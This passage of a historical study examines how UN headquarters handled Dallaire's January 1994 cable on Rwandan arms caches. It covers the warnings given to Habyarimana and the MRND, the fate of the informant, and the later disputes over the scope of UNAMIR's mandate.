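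Riza said that Annan was in New York at the time, but he did not say that Annan was present when the decision was made. He said that he himself was supervising the mission. Dobbs writes, based on the markings on the documents, that Riza drafted both replies and that the first bears Annan's signature. According to the Inquiry, Riza signed both in Annan's name. Annan was responsible for what his department sent out, and he saw Dallaire's cable, but it is unclear how much he was involved in the decision.

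Marrack Goulding and James Jonah, both under-secretaries-general for political affairs, told the Inquiry that they did not see the cable when it arrived. Jonah had delivered the December warning to Habyarimana, so he was better placed than most to judge what another warning would achieve.

Boutros-Ghali said he saw the cable only later. Riza recalled that his department's cables went to the Secretary-General's staff on the 38th floor, who often sent back instructions. This time they sent none, and Riza took that to mean all was well.

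### The argument from the mandate

The Inquiry and Dobbs both quote the second reply and give resolution 872 as its legal ground. Neither reports any mention of Chapter VI in it. Riza cited Chapter VI twenty years later in The Hague, where he said that the mandate fell under that chapter and did not allow even deterrent operations if they risked armed action, because the troops could use force only in self-defence.

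Headquarters could fairly say that collecting weapons was not among the tasks Resolution 872 gave UNAMIR. Riza's later argument was instead about "Chapter VI", shorthand for how much force the troops could use. That argument depends on a guess about how the militia would have reacted, because UNAMIR's soldiers would not have had to use any force if they had found the cache unguarded.

Dallaire told the conference that he had treated his mandate as "VI plus". He thought he could mount offensive operations to stop the parties from breaking the rules of the weapons secure area. According to Dobbs, he also believed that the Arusha Accords gave him clear authority to confiscate illegal weapons around Kigali. The argument from the Accords is weak, because they were a contract between Rwandans, and only the Council could give UNAMIR its powers. His argument from the mandate is stronger. The resolution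 required UNAMIR to contribute to security inside the area, and headquarters itself wanted Habyarimana to hear that the hidden weapons violated the area's rules. UNAMIR had also seized a store of arms as recently as 3 January. Headquarters had a reasonable reading of the resolution, but it overstated its case by using the word "clearly".

In practice, the reply also settled the status of Dallaire's draft rules of engagement. Riza knew the draft, and pointed out in The Hague that it dealt with self-defence first and crimes against humanity only afterwards. Dallaire said at the same session that he was eventually told he was not authorised. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's editors identify that answer as the cable of 11 January.

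Headquarters had less reason to refuse help to the informant. Dallaire recalled that UN doctrine at the time let him protect UN staff and property, but Rwandans in general only if they were in imminent danger or had reached a UN site. However, he wanted to put the informant on the first Hercules transport plane out of the country with some cash, rather than guard him in Kigali. That seems unlikely to have led to the use of force.

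### The trap and the safety of the troops

The closing words of the second reply suggest that fear of a fight mattered more to headquarters than the wording of the resolution. Riza confirmed that the casualties in Somalia were very much on the officials' minds. He called their caution "psychological more than anything else" and said they had not been comparing rules of engagement or mandates. He wrongly remembered that the American soldiers had died trying to seize weapons, which would have made a raid on an arms cache in Kigali look even more like a repetition of Somalia.

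He also gave military reasons. UNAMIR had a little over 2,000 troops, spread across Rwanda. Headquarters put the government's army at 40,000 to 50,000, and although it was dispersed too, it had overwhelming strength in Kigali. It was there to face the RPF but could turn on UNAMIR. Dallaire's own cable had also raised the possibility of a trap.

The cable contained a better argument for caution than any of these, though Riza did not use it. The Interahamwe wanted a clash with Belgian soldiers, who would have carried out the raid. If the militia had been waiting for them, Dallaire would have given it the clash it had failed to provoke on the Saturday.

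Dallaire did not believe there was a trap. He acknowledged in The Hague that headquarters was worried about one and that the operation carried a risk, but he judged that UNAMIR could manage it. He wanted to throw the extremists off balance. He reasoned that if they lost weapons, they would start making mistakes, UNAMIR would find more weapons, and the pressure might bring them back to the negotiations. He had little evidence to answer New York's doubts. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The "Genocide Fax"* quotes his 2004 testimony to the ICTR, in which he said that he had acted largely on instinct, on "information which had not yet been corroborated".

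In his account of the discussion, Riza described considering what might happen if UNAMIR raided the cache but did not mention considering what might happen if the weapons stayed there. Headquarters could have asked for a narrower operation, or for reconnaissance alone, and then made a second decision. Booh-Booh came close to offering this when he wrote that Dallaire would stop at the first sign of trouble.

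Some officials also seem to have distrusted Dallaire. Fred Eckhard, a UN spokesman, said in 1997 that they had felt the need to keep him "on a leash" because he was "champing at the bit". Dobbs, who quotes the remark from the Toronto *Globe and Mail*, writes that officials worried that Dallaire was exceeding his authority.

### The habits of the department

Michael Barnett, a political scientist who had worked at the US mission to the UN during the crisis, attributed the decision to the UN's culture. In his book *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002), he argued that peacekeeping officials had learned to judge what was right by the rules of consent, impartiality and minimal force. After Somalia, they had also come to see another failed mission as a danger to the UN itself. By these standards, refusing a risky raid was responsible, and they could refuse it with a clear conscience.

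Riza's testimony fits this explanation fairly well. He had recently joined the department from the UN mission in El Salvador, where he and his colleagues had worked on the assumption that both sides meant to keep the agreement they had signed. "We treated the Arusha agreement the same way," he said. By the end of December he and his colleagues were worried about Rwanda, but they were used to clashes and broken truces from many other places. An official used to working this way would naturally tell the president about a secret militia, seeing him as a partner who needed to know. Riza also said that when the cable arrived, nobody in the department knew of the August 1993 report in which the UN's own rapporteur had discussed genocide in Rwanda.

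They were also overworked. Riza said that 55 professional staff oversaw 16 or 17 operations with about 80,000 personnel, and that 14- to 16-hour days were normal. Barnett, who was also in The Hague, was more critical of the people who had given the department its task. He called the Arusha Accords "a house of cards" and said that those who sold the operation to the Security Council had "sugar coated" its problems.

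Another explanation puts more of the blame on governments. In its account of the fax, the Holocaust museum concludes that the Secretariat was carrying out the wishes of the Council, and above all of the permanent members, led by the United States. Those members pressed officials daily to avoid another Somalia, and the Clinton administration did not want to take significant risks in Rwanda. This pressure was real, but Riza did not describe consulting any government before sending the refusal. The officials decided within about a day, based on what they expected governments to want, which is close to what Barnett meant by culture.

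Two decades later, Beardsley, who had been in Kigali, described to Dobbs "a big disconnect between us in the field and New York" and a "Somalia syndrome" at headquarters.

General Babacar Faye of Senegal, another veteran of UNAMIR, spoke about the cable at a conference in Kigali on 8 April 2026. "Dallaire sent a telegram warning of genocide, but it was never understood," he said, as quoted in allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Umunota's *How genocide warnings were dismissed before the killings began* (2026) gives a harsher version of the same speech, in which headquarters "deliberately disregarded" the intelligence. According to that article, Faye sent the telegram with Dallaire, but in his memoir Dallaire describes writing it with Beardsley.

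The documents support Faye's own words better than the harsher version. Officials spent hours on the cable and answered it twice in about a day, so they did not disregard it. But they did not understand it, in the sense that they turned a warning about the possible extermination of the Tutsi into a complaint about weapons and training.

### What the Security Council heard

Headquarters did not take the cable to the Security Council. Riza said the officials had doubts about the information and wanted to see Habyarimana's reaction first. They had picked the American and French ambassadors in Kigali because both countries sat on the Council, and they expected both governments to inform their missions in New York. Belgium was not a member, but its soldiers were in Kigali. The department also needed permission to approach the Council, because Boutros-Ghali had his personal representative, Chinmaya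 Gharekhan, handle all such contacts. Riza admitted that it might have been a mistake not to take the initiative anyway.

Hannay, the former British ambassador, called Boutros-Ghali's rule "completely disastrous". He had protested against it at the time, and he did not think Gharekhan, who was not running the operations, could replace the people who were. Hannay said Rwanda's seat on the Council made a briefing nearly impossible, because its ambassador would have denied everything and reported it all back to Kigali, but he thought officials could still have found a way to tell everyone else. Gambari, Nigeria's ambassador at the time, believed people had exaggerated the effect of Rwanda's presence.

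In his preface to a volume of documents that the UN published after the genocide, Boutros-Ghali claimed that his special adviser had briefed the Council on 12 January 1994 about UNAMIR's reports and the UN's response. Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador, had presided over the Council that month and remembered no such briefing. He wrote to Boutros-Ghali, who invited him to a meeting with Gharekhan towards the end of 1995. "Fortunately or unfortunately", Gharekhan remarked, nobody kept records of the Council's informal meetings. Kovanda's *Tracing the Rwanda 'Genocide Fax'* (2014) reports that Boutros-Ghali stuck to his claim but eventually conceded that at least the Americans had known, and said that this should have been enough.

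Without records, nobody can rule out that Gharekhan said something general about Rwanda on 12 January. But others besides Kovanda denied that the Council had received the warning. Hannay spoke of "the warning from the UN that we did not get". In *Statement of Former New Zealand Ambassador to the UN Amb. Colin Keating* (2014), Keating told the Council that the Secretariat had "concealed" the cable. Riza is the strongest witness, because he would have had every reason to remember a briefing, and he said that the Secretariat never formally took the matter to the Council. He described officials who decided to wait and then dropped the matter, which is somewhat different from concealment.

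Boutros-Ghali's concession about the Americans was accurate. According to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, State Department records show that UN officials briefed the United States, Belgium and France on the crisis, both in Kigali and in New York. The Security Council's president for that month did not learn of the informant's claims, even though Rwanda's government, which had a seat on the Council, learned of them through Rwanda's president on 12 January.

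Riza doubted that telling the Council would have achieved much. He argued that it would not have turned UNAMIR into a Chapter VII force and that any extra troops would have taken months to arrive. The mood in New York supports his view. On 4 January Kovanda had reported home that most delegations thought the peace process was "progressing rather well". Gambari had instructions to get African conflicts off the Council's agenda and had hoped that Rwanda could soon come off it. Looking back, he did not think the cable would have overcome the great powers' reluctance. Kovanda replied that the Council would at least have had a chance to act. Hannay was sure only that the news would have leaked, which he suspected would have been a good thing.

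Riza was answering a larger question than Dallaire had raised, since Dallaire had not asked for more troops or a new mandate. Nobody asked the Security Council whether it would allow one search in Kigali, which it might well have tolerated even if it had refused both of those.

On 31 May 1994, nearly eight weeks into the genocide, Boutros-Ghali mentioned an arms cache in a written report to the Council. He wrote that the force commander had once asked to use force to recover it, and that headquarters had instructed him to insist that the gendarmerie recover it under UNAMIR's supervision. In January, headquarters had told Dallaire and Booh-Booh to see the president, and the Inquiry's account of the January replies contains no such instruction about the gendarmerie.

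## What happened when the government was told

### The three embassies

Booh-Booh and Dallaire carried out their instructions on 12 January, the day Dallaire had hoped to seize the weapons. They first met the heads of mission of Belgium, France and the United States. According to the United Nations Inquiry, the diplomats expressed serious concern and said they would consult their capitals. The American ambassador, David Rawson, cabled Washington the same day. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Transcript Annex II* lists his message as "UN Special Representative Asks for Support on Security Demarche".

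The French embassy also reported home that day. In the dispatch, which Dobbs quotes, French diplomats called the informant's account "serious" and "plausible" and noted that political violence in Kigali had just risen sharply. But they pointed to Twagiramungu's part in the affair and could not rule out "a disinformation maneuver designed to discredit the president".

Belgium had the most at stake, since the informant had described a plan to kill its soldiers. UNAMIR had no professional unit to evaluate intelligence, so it sent his reports to Belgian military intelligence in Brussels. By 2 February, a UNAMIR officer had seen some of the guns in the arms caches himself. Dobbs reports that Major Hock, the Rwanda analyst in Brussels, wrote that day that the information on the caches was neither "very reliable" nor "particularly useable".

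The United States, Belgium and France would not shelter the informant. Dallaire told the ICTR in 2004 that his officers had to tell the man to expect no protection from their embassies or from the UN. The testimony appears in *L'informateur « Jean-Pierre » selon le général Roméo Dallaire*.

Headquarters had also wanted the three ambassadors to approach Habyarimana themselves. He received them within two days, probably together with Tanzania's ambassador. But in the Inquiry's summary, the UN's note of his account of the meeting concerns the deadlock over the transitional government and does not mention weapons.

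### The president's answer

After meeting the diplomats, Booh-Booh and Dallaire went to Habyarimana. Booh-Booh wrote in a cable of 13 January, summarised by the United Nations Inquiry, that the president had seemed alarmed by the tone of the message. Habyarimana denied knowing what the militia was doing and promised to investigate. Dallaire had told Annan on 12 January that the president was "very scared" by the reports of arms caches, according to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's list of the cables.

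The two men also complained about the demonstration of 8 January, when the crowd harassed UNAMIR's civilian staff and attacked Rwandans, "all belonging to one ethnic group". Habyarimana said he had been unaware of the demonstrations. He apologised for any bad behaviour towards UNAMIR personnel and suggested that the two men raise both matters with the leaders of the MRND.

It is hard to believe that Habyarimana had not heard about the demonstration, which had taken place in the capital four days earlier and had helped prevent the swearing-in of the government he was supposed to lead. Dallaire testified that the demonstrators, who included some of the president's guards, proclaimed their loyalty to the president. If Habyarimana was pretending not to know about the demonstration, he may also have been pretending not to know about the militia's weapons.

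Headquarters had told Booh-Booh and Dallaire to assume that President Habyarimana did not know. There were already reasons to doubt this, the first being Jonah's warning in December. The militia was said to be training in army camps, and Habyarimana was a major-general as well as head of state. In *L'informateur « Jean-Pierre » selon le général Roméo Dallaire*, Dallaire also testified that weapons had left Kigali and gone north towards the president's home town before UNAMIR could establish the weapons secure area.

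None of this proves that Habyarimana approved of arming the Interahamwe. He may have been alarmed because he had just learned of a plot, or because he had just learned that the UN knew about it. But the UN's approach depended on him not knowing about the weapons and still being powerful enough to have them collected. If he did know, the UN had shown him how much it had found out. If, as the informant believed, he no longer controlled all of his party, telling him might achieve little.

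### The party's answer

Later that day Booh-Booh and Dallaire saw the president of the MRND, Mathieu Ngirumpatse, and its national secretary. Dallaire remembered a long conversation at the party's headquarters. Both officials denied that the MRND or its militia had anything to do with the activities in question. Booh-Booh and Dallaire urged them to investigate and report back as soon as possible.

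The informant had told Marchal that he dealt directly with the MRND's president for money and supplies. If that was true, the UN had just described the militia's secret weapons to one of the men paying for them and asked him to investigate.

Booh-Booh reported that Habyarimana and the party officials were "bewildered by the specificity of the information". The details probably made the warning more convincing than a vague accusation would have been. They also showed the party's leaders that someone on the inside was talking to UNAMIR. The informant was an obvious suspect because he was in charge of handing out weapons.

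### The caches on 12 and 13 January

That evening the informant took Amadou Deme, a Senegalese UNAMIR officer, into the MRND's headquarters. Captain Claeys, the Belgian intelligence officer, went with them but stayed outside because a white man could not go in. According to Dobbs, Deme saw a stack of about 50 automatic rifles in canvas bags, along with sealed boxes of ammunition. Dallaire testified that the weapons were in the basement and were brand new, some still in their wrapping. He also remembered grenades, and said the party rented the building from General Ndindiliyimana, the commander of the gendarmerie.

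If Dallaire remembered the meeting place correctly, the party's leaders had denied any involvement in the very building where Deme saw the guns.

The following evening the informant took UNAMIR officers to three more places around Kigali. The largest store, of more than 100 automatic rifles, was near his home in the Kanombe district. Dobbs describes all three as places where weapons were kept, but it is less certain that anyone from UNAMIR saw the weapons. Raphaël Constant, the lawyer for Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, one of the officers on trial at the ICTR, suggested to Dallaire that Deme had seen the only cache and that the informant had merely pointed out the other sites. Dallaire, speaking from memory, thought his officers had confirmed four others, according to the transcript in *L'informateur « Jean-Pierre » selon le général Roméo Dallaire*. Constant said there were 135 weapons in the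 party building, while Dallaire recalled a little over 50.

According to Claeys's report on the 13 January meeting, the informant proposed moving guns from his own house to the MRND's headquarters so that UNAMIR would find more there if it searched. Dobbs reads this as eagerness to link the weapons to the MRND. The informant may have wanted only to make a real connection easier to prove. But if he was willing to add guns to the party's basement, he could also have put some there before Deme's visit the day before the meeting. The visit therefore confirmed that the guns existed and that the informant had access to them, but it was weaker evidence of who had ordered them stored there.

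Headquarters had told UNAMIR to approach Habyarimana only if it was convinced that the information was "absolutely reliable", according to the cable reproduced in PBS Frontline's *The UN's response*. Dallaire had expressed reservations about the informant only a day earlier, and his officers had not yet seen any of the caches when he and Booh-Booh delivered the warning. The officers got their best evidence that evening, when the president and the party already knew that UNAMIR knew about their activities.

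UNAMIR did not raid the party building. Dallaire told the ICTR he understood his orders to mean that he could keep listening to the informant but not act on what he heard. He also said that when he showed Booh-Booh possible targets, including sites in the president's home village, Booh-Booh ordered him to stop such operations and even to stop thinking about them. By contrast, Booh-Booh had passed on Dallaire's plan in the cable of 11 January without objecting to it.

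### Did the warning speed up the distribution of weapons?

In his report of 13 January, Booh-Booh wrote that the MRND's president, Ngirumpatse, had "seemed unnerved". He added that Ngirumpatse "is reported to have subsequently ordered an accelerated distribution of weapons".

A party leader might give such an order because handing out the guns would make them harder to seize and would arm people who might use them. UNAMIR could empty a store of 100 rifles in one raid, but if the party gave those rifles to 100 men, UNAMIR would have to search 100 homes. The party's leaders now knew that the UN had learned about the stores, and they had some time to act because the UN had asked for an investigation and had not announced a search.

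Booh-Booh did not name the source of the report, but it was probably the informant. Dallaire testified that at the meeting on 13 January the informant described the leaders of the MRND and the Interahamwe as very nervous. The informant said he had been ordered to speed up the distribution of weapons because the leaders no longer thought the hiding places were safe. These were to go to army officers, civilians and some politicians, who would hide them. The leaders wanted to know how the UN had got its information, though they did not yet suspect him in particular.

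The story seems to rest on one man, who was asking for protection and had reason to make the danger sound urgent. He was also well placed to know, since he was responsible for distributing the weapons. Dallaire found it especially persuasive that the informant could repeat to UNAMIR what Dallaire and Booh-Booh had discussed with the MRND's president, so he either had access to the party's leadership or knew someone who did.

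It is harder to separate the effect of the warning from what the party was going to do anyway. Before anyone had spoken to Habyarimana, the informant expected to hand out the arms within a day or two, and party and army leaders had reportedly decided on 7 January to move their hidden weapons. On 2 February Booh-Booh wrote to New York that the militias were stockpiling arms and "may possibly be preparing to distribute" them. That wording would be odd if he believed that they had rushed the weapons out three weeks earlier.

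The informant probably reported an order to distribute weapons faster, which would have been a sensible response to the warning. No good evidence shows how many guns were distributed because of it.

Booh-Booh nevertheless thought the approach had been "a good one". He expected that it might force the accused to find "alternative ways of jeopardizing the peace process", especially around Kigali. This was a modest success, since he assumed they would keep trying to wreck the agreement. Dallaire's testimony partly supports him, because the informant had said that the disclosure upset the leaders' plans. Dallaire had wanted the raid partly to unsettle the extremists. But a successful raid would also have taken away their guns, while after the warning they still had them and knew they needed to hide them better.

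### The telephone call of 14 January

Headquarters wanted Habyarimana to report within 48 hours of the meeting, by 14 January. He spoke to the Secretary-General that day, but about something else.

Boutros-Ghali first talked to Booh-Booh, who told him the parties had still not formed the transitional government. Boutros-Ghali asked him to tell President Habyarimana that every day of delay might cost the UN many thousands of dollars and was causing difficulties with the Security Council. Habyarimana telephoned at half past seven that evening and said he needed the support of Booh-Booh and the ambassadors to impose a solution on the parties. According to the note in the UN's files, which the United Nations Inquiry quotes, Boutros-Ghali assured him that the UN "trusted his leadership". He also warned that the UN would have to withdraw if there was no progress. Habyarimana said this would be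 a disaster for his country and promised to do his best.

The Inquiry's account of the call does not mention the militia, the weapons or the deadline. If Boutros-Ghali had not yet seen Dallaire's cable, as he later said, he may not have known there was a deadline. From Habyarimana's point of view, however, the UN had threatened him with consequences on Wednesday and expressed its trust in him on Friday.

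The threat to withdraw was also aimed at the wrong people. It might worry a president who wanted the peace agreement to work, but the organisers of the Saturday demonstration, by the informant's account, wanted to drive the Belgians out and would have seen a UN withdrawal as a success. The American government's position was similar to Boutros-Ghali's. Dobbs found in State Department records that it held that the Rwandan factions should "assume their responsibilities" under the Accords, and hinted that UNAMIR might otherwise leave.

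Habyarimana never told UNAMIR what he had done about the weapons, as Booh-Booh confirmed in his cable of 2 February. By then Booh-Booh was reporting nightly grenade attacks and political and ethnic killings. Under headquarters' instructions, the matter should then have been referred to the Security Council.

Dallaire described what tended to happen when UNAMIR left weapons and arrests to the Rwandan authorities. At first UNAMIR handed the weapons it found to local officials, because guarding them was not part of its mandate. When the weapons began to disappear, it started keeping them itself. In January an overloaded minibus, apparently from Burundi, had an accident and was found to be carrying guns, grenades and ammunition. The communal police and the gendarmerie removed the load at once, and UNAMIR had trouble tracking it afterwards. Dallaire said in *L'informateur « Jean-Pierre » selon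 le général Roméo Dallaire* that suspects arrested by the police for breaking the agreements would name senior people in the MRND or other parties and then go free.

### The informant's last meetings with UNAMIR

The informant kept talking to UNAMIR. According to Constant, the defence lawyer, UNAMIR officers went to an MRND rally on 16 January to check whether he was as important as he claimed, and saw him among the stewards. Dallaire did not remember the check, but he recalled that the informant had predicted a peaceful rally, with 100 to 150 men under his command to keep order, and that it had gone as he said. This supported the informant's claim to a position in the Interahamwe, but not his claims about what it was planning.

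At 7 p.m. on 20 January, UNAMIR officers met the informant again and told him that his request for political asylum had failed. Dallaire testified that he had been inclined to protect the man despite his orders. He decided against it because there were spies in his headquarters and he could not have kept the arrangement secret. The only safe course would have been to get the informant out of Rwanda, but no government had offered to take him.

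Dallaire, relying on memory, dated this meeting to about 22 January and said the informant listed around 20 places where weapons were hidden. Constant objected that this was roughly three times the usual figure of seven to nine. The title of Claeys's report gives the earlier date.

UNAMIR also asked to see the lists of Tutsi that the informant said he had compiled on the MRND's instructions. He refused, replying, "Where is my security?", according to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Genocide Fax*. He may have been keeping the lists to bargain for his family's protection, or he may have had none, and UNAMIR could not tell which. The UN and the three governments, by refusing him protection, had also given up their best chance of finding out whether the gravest claim in the cable was true.

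Claeys reported another meeting with the informant at 7 p.m. on 10 February. Other members of the Interahamwe now suspected the informant of passing their secrets to UNAMIR. He said they were sending him to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) for two months of commando training. Dallaire placed the last meeting between 15 and 17 February, but he was relying on a summary he had received on the 22nd and said he could not be precise. The informant disappeared soon after the meeting on the 10th. He had not gone to Zaire, and UNAMIR never heard from him again.

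## Further requests and the argument over the mandate, January to April 1994

### Requests and refusals

Dallaire kept trying to persuade headquarters to allow raids on arms caches while his officers were still meeting the informant. On 31 January he wrote a long memorandum for New York, arguing that UNAMIR's mandate permitted such raids. According to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, he relied on a clause of the Arusha Accords that asked the international force to "assist in the recovery" of weapons that civilians had received or had acquired illegally. He also warned that the army and the RPF both seemed to be preparing to fight again, even as both demanded that UNAMIR do more to end the deadlock.

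On 2 February Booh-Booh sent headquarters a formal request for deterrent operations, UNAMIR's term for planned searches and seizures. He and Dallaire wanted "determined and selective" operations against confirmed arms caches and people known to have illegal weapons. The United Nations Inquiry quotes much of the cable. Booh-Booh wrote that the army was stockpiling ammunition and trying to reinforce its positions in Kigali. If UNAMIR stayed on the defensive, he expected more assassinations and grenade attacks, and "quite possibly outright attacks on UNAMIR installations and personnel". Someone had already attacked his house. He argued that the searches would fulfil UNAMIR's mandate and keep UN staff safe. Headquarters had always accepted that peacekeepers could defend themselves, so the second reason was well chosen.

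Headquarters had less reason to be suspicious of this request than of the January plan. The civilian head of the mission supported it, it did not depend on one informant, and UNAMIR proposed to work with the Rwandan military. According to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, Booh-Booh and Dallaire also asked for a UN radio station so that UNAMIR could explain to Rwandans what it was doing.

Booh-Booh's support is hard to reconcile with what both men said in court years later. Dallaire testified that Booh-Booh had ordered him to stop even thinking about such operations, so either Booh-Booh changed his mind by February or Dallaire exaggerated. Booh-Booh told the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda in 2010 that he doubted anyone had distributed weapons. The tribunal's *Judgement and Sentence* (2012) against two MRND leaders gave this doubt no weight, since he had learned of the caches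 from UNAMIR's own reports.

Headquarters refused on 3 February, telling Dallaire that UNAMIR "cannot take an active role" in recovering illegal weapons and should keep to a "monitoring function". The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *General Dallaire sent the following cables about Jean-Pierre Turatsinze*, a dated list of the correspondence, includes a cable UNAMIR sent the same day. It reported that Rwanda's defence minister had asked for the mission's help in cracking down on illegal weapons, and it may have crossed with the refusal.

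On 15 February Dallaire made a more modest proposal for deterrent operations "supported by" the gendarmerie and the army, explaining that neither had the resources to seal off and search an area alone. He promised to send New York the details so that officials could check them against the mandate. Annan replied the next day with questions about the whole concept. He insisted that public security was the responsibility of the Rwandan authorities and must remain so. He reminded Dallaire that the Council had authorised UNAMIR only to contribute to Kigali's security, including in a weapons secure area "established by repeat by the parties". In cables, "repeat" marked emphasis. Annan cited the wrong resolution number and did not respond to the renewed request for a radio station.

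### The Belgian foreign minister's letter

Willy Claes, Belgium's foreign minister, wrote to Boutros-Ghali to argue for a stronger mandate. The Inquiry dates his letter to 14 February but notes that the UN's published collection of documents dates it to 14 March. The earlier date would place the letter a day before Dallaire's renewed request and more than seven weeks before the genocide began, while the later date would place it only about three weeks before the genocide.

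February is much more likely. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum lists a cable from Annan about the letter as number 462, dated 14 February. Headquarters seems to have numbered its cables in sequence, sending number 363 on 3 February, 479 on 16 February and 990 on 7 April. Number 462 therefore fits mid-February and would be far too low for mid-March.

Belgium was asking for more power for UNAMIR at about the same time as its commander was. The Inquiry found no sign that the Secretariat or other interested governments had seriously considered Claes's proposal.

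### The end of February

On 17 February the Council expressed deep concern about security in Kigali and reminded the parties of their duty to respect the weapons secure area. UN officials handed the statement to Habyarimana on the 19th. Two days later assassins killed Félicien Gatabazi, a minister and the secretary-general of the Social Democratic Party. The next day a crowd killed Martin Bucyana, president of the CDR, a radical Hutu party.

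On 23 February, Dallaire reported abundant information about weapons distribution and "death squad target lists", and warned that any spark could have catastrophic consequences. But neither he nor Booh-Booh described the latest violence as an attack on the Tutsi. Booh-Booh wrote the next day that UNAMIR had no conclusive evidence of an ethnic motive, and Dallaire discounted such a motive at a meeting with the Belgian, French and American ambassadors on 2 March. In these weeks, UNAMIR mostly warned of a collapse of the peace process and a return to war.

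The RPF was adding to that danger. In an assessment dated 21 February, Dallaire reported incursions into the demilitarised zone but said the intruders might have been government sympathisers "dressed as RPF", according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. On 3 March he wrote to the RPF's commander, Paul Kagame, to protest about troops in the zone and the expulsion of UNAMIR's duty staff from the parliament complex, according to the museum's summary of the letter.

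Dallaire could still move his own soldiers. In a cable of 27 February, *Reinforcement of the KWSA and terror tactics in Kigali* (1994), he told New York that he intended to bring two Ghanaian companies from the demilitarised zone into the capital to take over guard duties temporarily. As with the raid, he announced the plan rather than asking for permission, but this one involved no searches.

### Did the mandate allow a raid?

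Dallaire was right that the Accords called for the UN to help recover illegal weapons. But the clause he quoted gave the foreign force the job of assisting, which implies that someone else, presumably the Rwandan authorities, would lead. The clause therefore supports a joint search better than a raid by UNAMIR alone. Since the Accords could not add to UNAMIR's powers, the clause is more useful as evidence that both parties consented to searches.

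Headquarters had accepted in January that the caches violated the weapons secure area. Georges Rutaganda, an Interahamwe leader, argued before the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda in 2010 that they did not, because the guns were meant to protect MRND leaders from assassins. The tribunal found that military authorities had provided guns that were widely distributed to militiamen, starting in 1993. Although the Interahamwe had never signed the agreement on the secure area, the caches still violated it because the government had signed and its own army was supplying the guns. This does not settle whether UNAMIR or the Rwandan police should have seized the weapons.

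Dallaire's strongest argument for the raids was UNAMIR's duty to contribute to the security of Kigali, which the Council set as a goal without listing the means. A force that knew where a militia kept 135 rifles and left them there would contribute little to that security. Keating, New Zealand's ambassador, called the wording a "slim reed" in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum transcript, but in April 1994 he thought it was enough to argue that Dallaire could use force to protect civilians. However, patrols and checkpoints also contribute to security, and the duty to contribute does not by itself permit every measure that would help.

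Headquarters' strongest argument was that Boutros-Ghali had recommended a role in recovering weapons and the Council had left it out. The rest of resolution 872 fits this reading, since it mostly told UNAMIR to monitor, investigate and report. If someone broke the protocol on merging the two armies, UNAMIR was to investigate, on its own initiative if necessary, take the matter up with the parties responsible and report to the Secretary-General. This is close to what headquarters ordered in January, when it sent Booh-Booh and Dallaire to the president. But the same passage weakens the case for the January ban on reconnaissance. The informant had accused the army of secretly training and arming a militia, which would arguably have broken the protocol, so UNAMIR had some authority to go and look.

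By February, headquarters accepted that UNAMIR could support the gendarmerie's efforts to recover weapons. This also undercut the argument that the Council had excluded weapons recovery by omitting it from the mandate, because if it had, UNAMIR could not have helped the gendarmerie either. The remaining dispute was over who should lead a search.

Annan emphasized "by the parties" to answer that question, but in the resolution the phrase describes who establishes the area, which the parties had done on 24 December. It does not specify who enforces the rules inside it. Annan's conclusion follows only if whoever creates a zone must also police it. Dallaire had the better reading of the sentence, though Annan probably understood better what Washington had wanted from it, since the United States had pressed for amendments to narrow the mandate.

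Annan's last premise was that the Rwandan authorities were responsible for policing. This follows from the ordinary principle that a state polices its own territory and peacekeepers work there with its consent. The Council seems to have assumed as much in the resolution, since it instructed UNAMIR to investigate and report on incidents involving the gendarmerie and the police. That instruction also suggests that the Council did not fully trust either force.

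The principle is weaker if the state asks for help, as the defence minister did on 3 February. The government was also divided over the weapons. Abdul Ruzibiza, a former RPF soldier, wrote that Prime Minister Agathe Uwilingiyimana demanded on 19 January that the defence minister use his legal powers to recover guns from civilians. Her opponents then accused her of complicity with the RPF. Université Paris 1's *Annexe 48* (2010), a collection of testimony and documents on the arming of the militias, includes the passage.

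Judged by its text alone, the resolution clearly allowed UNAMIR to conduct a search with the gendarmerie, while its authority to conduct a raid alone was arguable either way. Headquarters was entitled to choose the narrower reading, but the resolution did not require it to.

### Searching with the gendarmerie

Dallaire and headquarters both accepted some form of joint search but disagreed over who should run it. Rwandan gendarmes would provide the legal authority and UNAMIR the trained soldiers, which would help protect the UN from accusations that it was taking over the country's police. Dallaire wanted UNAMIR to run the operation with Rwandan support. Headquarters wanted the Rwandans to run it with UNAMIR's support, although Dallaire had explained that the Rwandans did not have the resources.

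A former Interahamwe leader, whom investigators interviewed as a protected witness in May 1997, said the militia was warned when UNAMIR wanted to search a place in Kigali. According to the witness, UNAMIR had to ask the gendarmerie's commander, General Ndindiliyimana, for authorisation. Before giving it, the general would warn Ngirumpatse, the president of the MRND. Ngirumpatse would pass the warning to Robert Kajuga, the head of the Interahamwe, who would tell the local militia chief to move the guns to another part of the city.

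As an example, the witness said that one evening Kajuga summoned Aloys Ngirabatware, the militia's chief in the Remera district, and told him that UNAMIR would search his sector the next day. That night Kajuga loaded the weapons into his own car and drove them to Gikondo, another district. Belgian soldiers went straight to Ngirabatware's house in the morning and found nothing. When UNAMIR later searched Gikondo, the militia there had also received a warning, and the soldiers again found no weapons.

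This witness knew of Ndindiliyimana's role only from Kajuga and Ngirumpatse. *Former Rwandan gendarmerie boss pleads not guilty* reported that prosecutors charged the general with sabotaging joint disarmament operations by leaking the locations of searches. The ICTR's appeal judges acquitted him in 2014. The evidence against the MRND is stronger. In 2012 the tribunal found it proved beyond reasonable doubt that Ngirumpatse and the party's executive bureau had instigated the hiding of weapons. Two witnesses had testified that Ngirumpatse told the Interahamwe's national committee to hide them because UNAMIR was going to search. The man interviewed in 1997 may have been one of the two, but the judges also relied on what the informant had told Captain Claeys.

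UNAMIR's results fit this account. Booh-Booh testified that more than a thousand patrols had found nine pistols. He therefore doubted that there were many weapons, but advance warnings would also explain the result. Ngirumpatse claimed at his trial that he and a colleague had invited Dallaire and Claeys to search for hidden weapons on 13 January, and that the two officers refused. If he did make the offer, he could have been bluffing, or the party could already have moved the guns that Deme saw in its building the evening before.

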